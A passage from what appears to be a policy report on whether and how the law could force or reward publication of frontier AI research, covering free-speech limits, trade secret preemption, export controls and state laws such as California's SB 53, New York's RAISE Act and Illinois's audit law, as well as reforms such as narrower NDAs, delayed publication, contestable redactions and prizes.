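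The kind of speech affects how strictly a court reviews such a law. Governments can fairly easily require a business to include plain, uncontroversial facts in its advertising to avoid misleading customers. For other commercial speech, the government usually has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates what people say generally has to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

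Bernal applied the middle test to AB 2013 because information about training data can help customers choose between models. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but did not consider that enough to suspend the law. He left open whether California could have achieved its aim with a less demanding rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in a brief supporting the state on this point, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

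That argument is much weaker for research. A customer might want to know whether a model learned from personal data, but hardly needs to know how the learning rate changed during training. If a court decided that a duty to publish such details had nothing to do with informing customers, it would probably apply the strictest test. The government would then have to explain why it could not send inspectors or have companies report to a regulator in confidence. Hattingh thinks rules limited to factual safety disclosures are fairly secure, but a duty to publish nearly all frontier research would go far beyond them.

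### Which laws would Congress have to change?

| Layer of American law | What it does | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Lets owners sue in federal court | Congress |
| Economic Espionage Act | Makes trade secret theft a crime | Congress |
| State statutes and judge-made law | Let owners sue under state law | Each state, or Congress for all of them |
| Contract law | Lets employers enforce NDAs | Each state, or Congress for all of them |

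Congress would have to say clearly that it was overriding state law, because the existing federal trade secret statute leaves state claims in place. Congress could also restrict NDAs in AI research, as it did for sexual harassment and assault disputes in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which stops courts from enforcing NDAs signed before the dispute arose. The court that blocked the Federal Trade Commission's ban on non-competes held that the agency lacked the authority to issue it, but that ruling does not limit Congress.

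Overriding state law does not remove the need to pay compensation. In *Monsanto*, the EPA argued that federal law had displaced Missouri's protection of trade secrets, so there was no property left to take. The Court replied that if Congress could do this, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

A state acting alone could achieve less. If California repealed its statute and voided NDAs, companies could still sue under the federal Act, although they might find it harder to show that an employee had a duty of confidence. A federal regulator would also need permission from Congress to publish companies' research. Under a 1948 law, the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees can go to prison for disclosing confidential information without authority, according to the Congressional Research Service.

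### What if one country acts alone?

Suppose the United States repealed trade secret law and stopped enforcing NDAs, but Britain changed nothing. An American company could move its most secretive team to London without moving its data centres, because researchers can run experiments on computers in another country. But if one of the London engineers took a job in California, her new employer could freely use any secret method she brought with her in the United States, even though the company could sue her in Britain.

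The new employer might still have trouble selling the result abroad. The EU directive lets companies take action against imported goods that benefit significantly from a misappropriated secret, although it isn't clear that a model running on an American server counts as "goods". This risk would make some American companies more careful, even without an American law.

A smaller country would have much less influence. If Britain alone repealed its law, Google could move DeepMind's most sensitive projects to California, and Britain would lose research without gaining much openness. The United States has more power to act alone because it has most of the leading laboratories, but it could also lose the most. Chinese companies could learn from former employees of American laboratories with less fear of American lawsuits, while Chinese law would still protect their own secrets.

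A duty to publish would be harder to escape if it applied to selling a model in a country, not just to doing research there. AB 2013 works this way because it covers models available to Californians wherever the developer trained them. But rivals that did not sell in that market could read the published research without publishing their own. This is one reason the AI Futures Project includes total research transparency in its proposed treaty between the United States and China.

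### Could governments replace private secrecy with their own?

A government that wants to keep AI methods from foreign rivals can now rely partly on companies to keep them secret for commercial reasons. If abolition made leaks more common, officials might turn to export controls. American rules already treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so if the government put advanced training methods on the control list, a company might need a licence before some of its foreign researchers could work on them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped them four months later. China added content-recommendation algorithms to its export control list in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok.

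American export controls generally exempt information that is already public. A researcher might therefore be free to post an uncontrolled method but not to explain a controlled one privately to a foreign colleague. Forbidding publication to close this gap would raise serious free-speech problems. In the 1990s several American courts considered whether export rules could stop people from publishing encryption code, and two federal appeals courts treated such code as speech.

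Classification would go further, since anyone who disclosed a classified method could go to prison. The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so it would first have to gain control of a private company's research by funding the work or taking over the project. Congress could also write a special rule for AI, as it did for nuclear weapons. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can already order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm national security, and thousands of these orders are in force. If repeal led a company to seek a patent on a powerful training method, the government could still block its publication.

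State secrecy could leave researchers worse off. A company can choose to publish a method that has lost its commercial value, but it needs the government's permission to release a classified one. An engineer who now risks a lawsuit for explaining her work might risk a criminal trial instead. Governments would probably classify only the methods they considered most dangerous or valuable, which are also the ones frontier companies guard most closely today.

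## Which narrower reforms could bring more research into the open?

A legislature could keep trade secret law but limit how long protection lasts, narrow NDAs, require companies to publish particular kinds of information, or pay them to publish. Most of these reforms would reveal more about how safe AI models are than about how companies train them.

### Narrower NDAs

Hrdy and Seaman would reverse the courts' usual assumption that an employee's NDA is valid. An NDA limited to trade secrets would stay enforceable. If an NDA covered more, the employer would have to prove that the information was neither public nor generally known in the industry, and that the agreement did not stop people from using their general skill and experience in a new job. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, approved a model law in 2021 that takes a similar approach.

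*Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* suggests two versions of this reform. In the stricter one, a court would throw out the whole confidentiality clause if it reached beyond trade secrets. Employers object that they need contracts as well because trade secret claims are hard to win. According to the note, this amounts to admitting that they use contracts to win claims that would otherwise fail. In the milder version, NDAs could cover other information if they were narrow in subject, time and place. A limit on place makes little sense for research, since anyone in the world can read a method posted online.

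Neither reform would let the engineer reveal that a certain data order cuts training costs by a tenth, because the trick is a trade secret. She could talk about results that no longer have commercial value, or general lessons about training. Some of this would be useful to a student, but most would probably come out in talks and blog posts rather than papers. Hrdy and Seaman's proposal also would not cover agreements between businesses, so Anthropic could still restrict what an evaluator like METR publishes.

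The main objection is that the line between an engineer's experience and her employer's secrets would stay unclear. Google's NDA excluded generally known information, but a California court still found that it worked as a non-compete because it could stop employees from describing their professional experience to prospective employers. Google's lawyers could not draft a safe clause, so an engineer is unlikely to be sure which parts of a clause she may ignore. Narrower NDAs are worth having because they would make it easier to change jobs and to speak about dangers, but they would lead to few new papers on frontier methods.

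### Secrets that expire

Hrdy and Seaman would let an NDA last as long as the information stays secret, with no fixed time limit, as a Georgia statute already does. This suits a chemical formula that may be valuable for fifty years. Many AI training methods are out of date within a few years, so their owners would lose less from a fixed term.

A fixed term for AI secrets doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate, but it could take two forms. The law could stop companies from suing over a leaked method after, say, two years. Companies could still protect their methods by practical means, so the methods would often stay secret. This version would also probably conflict with the TRIPS agreement, which protects information for as long as it is secret and valuable. Alternatively, the law could require companies to publish each method after a delay. This duty to publish would raise the constitutional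 problems described in the previous section, but the delay would let companies keep most of the profit from short-lived methods.

Frontier companies seem to be three months to a year ahead of open-weight models. Suppose a method earns a company $100 million a year until rivals have something equally good, and rivals need six months to adopt a published method. The table shows what publishing after a 12-month delay would cost the company, ignoring leaks.

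| When rivals would catch up without publication | Profit if the method stays secret | Profit if the company publishes after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | $25m | $25m |
| After 12 months | $100m | $100m |
| After 3 years | $300m | $150m |

If a method keeps a company ahead for only as long as a model does, the company loses nothing by disclosing it after the delay. But some methods probably stay valuable longer than the models they helped to train, and their owners would lose a lot.

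In the earlier worked example, a method lasts three years and has a 20% chance of leaking each year. Secrecy is worth $244 million under current law, but it would be worth $212 million if the company had to publish after two years and $140 million if it had to publish after one. A company that had to spend $200 million to find the method would therefore go ahead with a two-year delay but not with a one-year delay.

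A longer delay protects more research but makes the publications less useful. Details of a two-year-old training method would come too late to help anyone judge whether a model trained with it was safe to release. They could still help universities and small companies, which may never have learned the method. Some ideas, like the Transformer, stay useful for much longer.

Enforcement would be harder than choosing the delay. If the delay began when a company released a model, the company could use a method internally for years without publishing it. Outsiders couldn't tell when a discovery was made, so the delay couldn't easily begin there either. Starting it at the first training run above a certain size would be more practical, because large runs leave records that an inspector can check. Even then, the inspector would need to know whether the company had described everything important,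 and the company could follow the rule with a paper too vague to use.

### Redactions that a regulator can contest

Some American states already require frontier developers to publish safety information but let them redact trade secrets. The question is who decides whether a redaction is justified.

California's SB 53 requires companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five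 years.

SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company fails to publish a document that complies with the law, and could presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction is such a failure. But that is a small penalty for a company whose secret may be worth $100 million.

Martinez points out that the redaction rule also applies only to documents that companies publish. Developers often license information from other companies under NDAs, so the law could require a developer to report something that a contract requires it to keep confidential.

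New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally differed more from California's SB 53, but the governor signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its redaction clause now matches California's almost word for word (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office may consider further publication requirements. The office could ask for full copies of the frameworks, but the Act does not expressly let it overrule a redaction. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

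In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California had removed audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the state, as well as before publishing it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Officials checking whether a redaction is justified therefore start with a copy that lacks the information they need.

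The European Union's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, while the public gets a summary of the training data. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish between disclosure to the public and disclosure to a regulator, since only public disclosure raises a serious risk of copying. According to Margoni and King (2026), European law makes secrecy conditional, and the Trade Secrets Directive recognises disclosures that EU law requires or allows. A company therefore cannot refuse a regulator's request merely because the information is a trade secret.

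What the public can see in Europe is still disputed. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* reports that developers cite trade secrets to resist describing their datasets and filtering methods, and argues that trade secrecy cannot justify every refusal. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright Compliance and Confidentiality Finding Common Ground in Generative AI* (2025) recommends standard disclosure templates that protect real secrets. It also cites the view that a company should have to justify secrecy under a public-interest test.

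Hattingh has the most detailed proposal for the American laws. Under it, a company could not redact a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company would send its proposed redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the company could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the same information, and would then publish the revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge secrecy claims.

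Suppose a company invents a cheap way to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and a competitor could copy it from a one-sentence description. The company may now be able to redact the whole test, even though nobody can judge the result without knowing how the company got it. Hattingh's rule would require the company to publish enough for outsiders to judge the test. The data-ordering trick would stay secret, because it makes training cheaper and reveals little about danger. The rule would require the company to publish a training method only if the method affected the risk, for instance by teaching a model to reason in a form that people cannot read.

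*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* describes a basic difficulty with such exceptions: it is hard to know whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. Hattingh's procedure partly avoids this, because the attorney general sees the information in confidence. But officials would need enough technical knowledge to see why a detail mattered, and even METR missed points that outside experts later raised.

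Keller and Aplin doubt that exceptions are the right approach. They accept that trade secret claims can obstruct the public's right to know about AI, but they expect broad exceptions to be uncertain, to cover too much and to work badly. For example, if a law exempted everything "in the public interest", a company could not predict which secrets it would lose, and a competitor could claim that almost any method affected the public. The company could then write less down, so there would be less to disclose. Keller and Aplin would rather give third parties a role in AI transparency and make someone responsible for protecting the public interest.

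These objections are strong against a broad exception but weaker against Hattingh's, which covers only catastrophic risks and includes a review. The two approaches could also work together. An auditor with full access could tell the attorney general which redactions matter, partly making up for the state's lack of expertise.

### Disclosing what a model can do

Companies could also reveal that they have reached a capability without saying how. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, proposes requiring a company to inform the public when it first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

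They also want companies to publish the goals and principles their models are trained to follow, and a safety case, meaning an argument for why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the safety cases, and no regulator would have to approve them. Governments could require all of this by law, or companies could commit to it voluntarily.

The announcements would give the public information that current law doesn't require companies to publish. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company releases a model. Companies must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. With the announcements, the public could learn that a company had a model able to carry out major cyberattacks, months before anyone could buy access to it.

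The main objection is that news of a success can help rivals decide what to work on. The race model discussed earlier also suggests that companies may become less careful if they learn that the race is close. Anonymity would help only a little, because so few companies are at the frontier that rivals could often guess which one had reported. Each company would also use its own definitions, so it could put off reporting by setting a high threshold or delaying the test. Still, announcing a success reveals much less than publishing the method, and this is probably the least burdensome way to give the public earlier warning.

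### Sharing internal models with rivals

Under a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency, a company that started using a model internally would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The company would not have to share the weights or explain how it trained the model.

Requiring companies to share their internal research models with rivals is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic builds a model for its own staff that lets them do a year's research in eight months. If nobody else has the model, Anthropic gains four months on every rival. If Google DeepMind's researchers can use it too, both companies speed up, so Anthropic gains no lead. DeepMind might even gain one, because it could spend its own money on something it did not have to share, such as better data for scientific research. Each company would have a reason to let somebody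 else pay for the best research model, so all of them might invest less in building one.

The economic argument against abolition, that it would reduce investment, also applies to shared access, but here the reduction is the aim. The proposal's author also expects shared access to let outsiders test internal models for dangerous behaviour and to make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. Compliance would be simpler to check than under total research transparency, because an inspector would only have to confirm that rivals had access to the same model as the company's own staff. The policy could also start in one country.

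The author admits that in the short term the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools. Having more companies near the front would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Companies would still want to build better coding models, because customers pay a lot for them. But they could offer rivals weakened versions of their tools or charge an absurd price, and the US government does not yet have the technical staff to check what companies use internally. If only American companies had to share, Chinese ones could keep automating their research and reduce the American lead.

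Distillation seems an even bigger problem, because rivals would have legal access to a company's best model. The rule would have to forbid distillation, and somebody would have to be able to detect it. Whatever its effect on the race, the reform would do little for readers of research papers, because it would give rivals a finished model without giving the public the model or the method.

### Paying companies to publish

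Rewards avoid most of the legal problems because a company can turn them down, but they have to match what the company earns from secrecy. Under current law, the government in the worked example would have to offer a company $194 million to publish a new method.

Prizes for publishing older methods could be much smaller. In the earlier example of a company with five rivals, publishing a method that four of them already know costs the company only $20 million a year. If the method had one useful year left, a prize of slightly more than $20 million would be enough to make publishing worthwhile. Prizes could therefore work best for methods that every large laboratory uses but nobody has published, which would still be new to universities and start-ups. However, companies might hold back papers they would otherwise have published and wait for a prize.

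A government could also offer computing time to researchers who agree to publish. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, although this part of the law depends on state funding. The law does not require users to publish their results, but the group's job includes recommending rules for who may use the cluster and how, and those rules could include a requirement to publish.

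Free computing time would not tempt a frontier company, which already has far more than a state could offer. But a university team with little to gain from secrecy would gladly agree to publish its results in exchange. The team could independently discover a method that companies already use in secret and publish it without anyone's permission. Readers would then get the method even though the companies had disclosed nothing. The main objection is cost, because some methods prove useful only in large training runs.

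Finally, a government could buy AI services only from companies that publish certain research. Suppose a contract brings in $200 million a year, of which $60 million is profit. That profit would be enough to persuade a company to publish detailed safety tests, or a method its main rivals already know, but not a new method worth $194 million more if kept secret. An agency might also have to choose between an open supplier and a better model. Contracts can also reduce openness. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency could agree to terms that keep a safety report from the public.

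Delayed publication would get the most training methods into print, but it would be hard to enforce. Rewards would be easier to introduce but could get only some methods published. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, since no government has tried most of these reforms on AI research.

| Reform | Methods disclosed | Effect on investment | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower NDAs | Few, mostly old results and general lessons | Small | Fairly easy, though courts must separate skill from secrets |
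| No lawsuits over leaks after a fixed term | Some, if employees choose to talk | Small for short-lived methods, larger for others | Fairly easy, except for dating each secret |
| Publication after one or two years | Many, but late | Small to large, depending on the delay | Hard |
| Public-interest exception with contestable redactions | Few, mostly safety tests | Small | Moderate, if the regulator has experts |
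| Capability disclosure | None | Small | Moderate, because companies set their own thresholds |
| Internal model transparency | None | Less spending on automating research, by design | Hard |
| Prizes | Some, mostly ones that large rivals already know | Neutral or positive | Moderate, because companies may hold back papers to win prizes |
| Public computing time | Some, mostly from universities and small companies | Positive | Easy |
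| Procurement conditions | Few, unless the contracts are very large | Small | Fairly easy for named documents, hard for "all research" |
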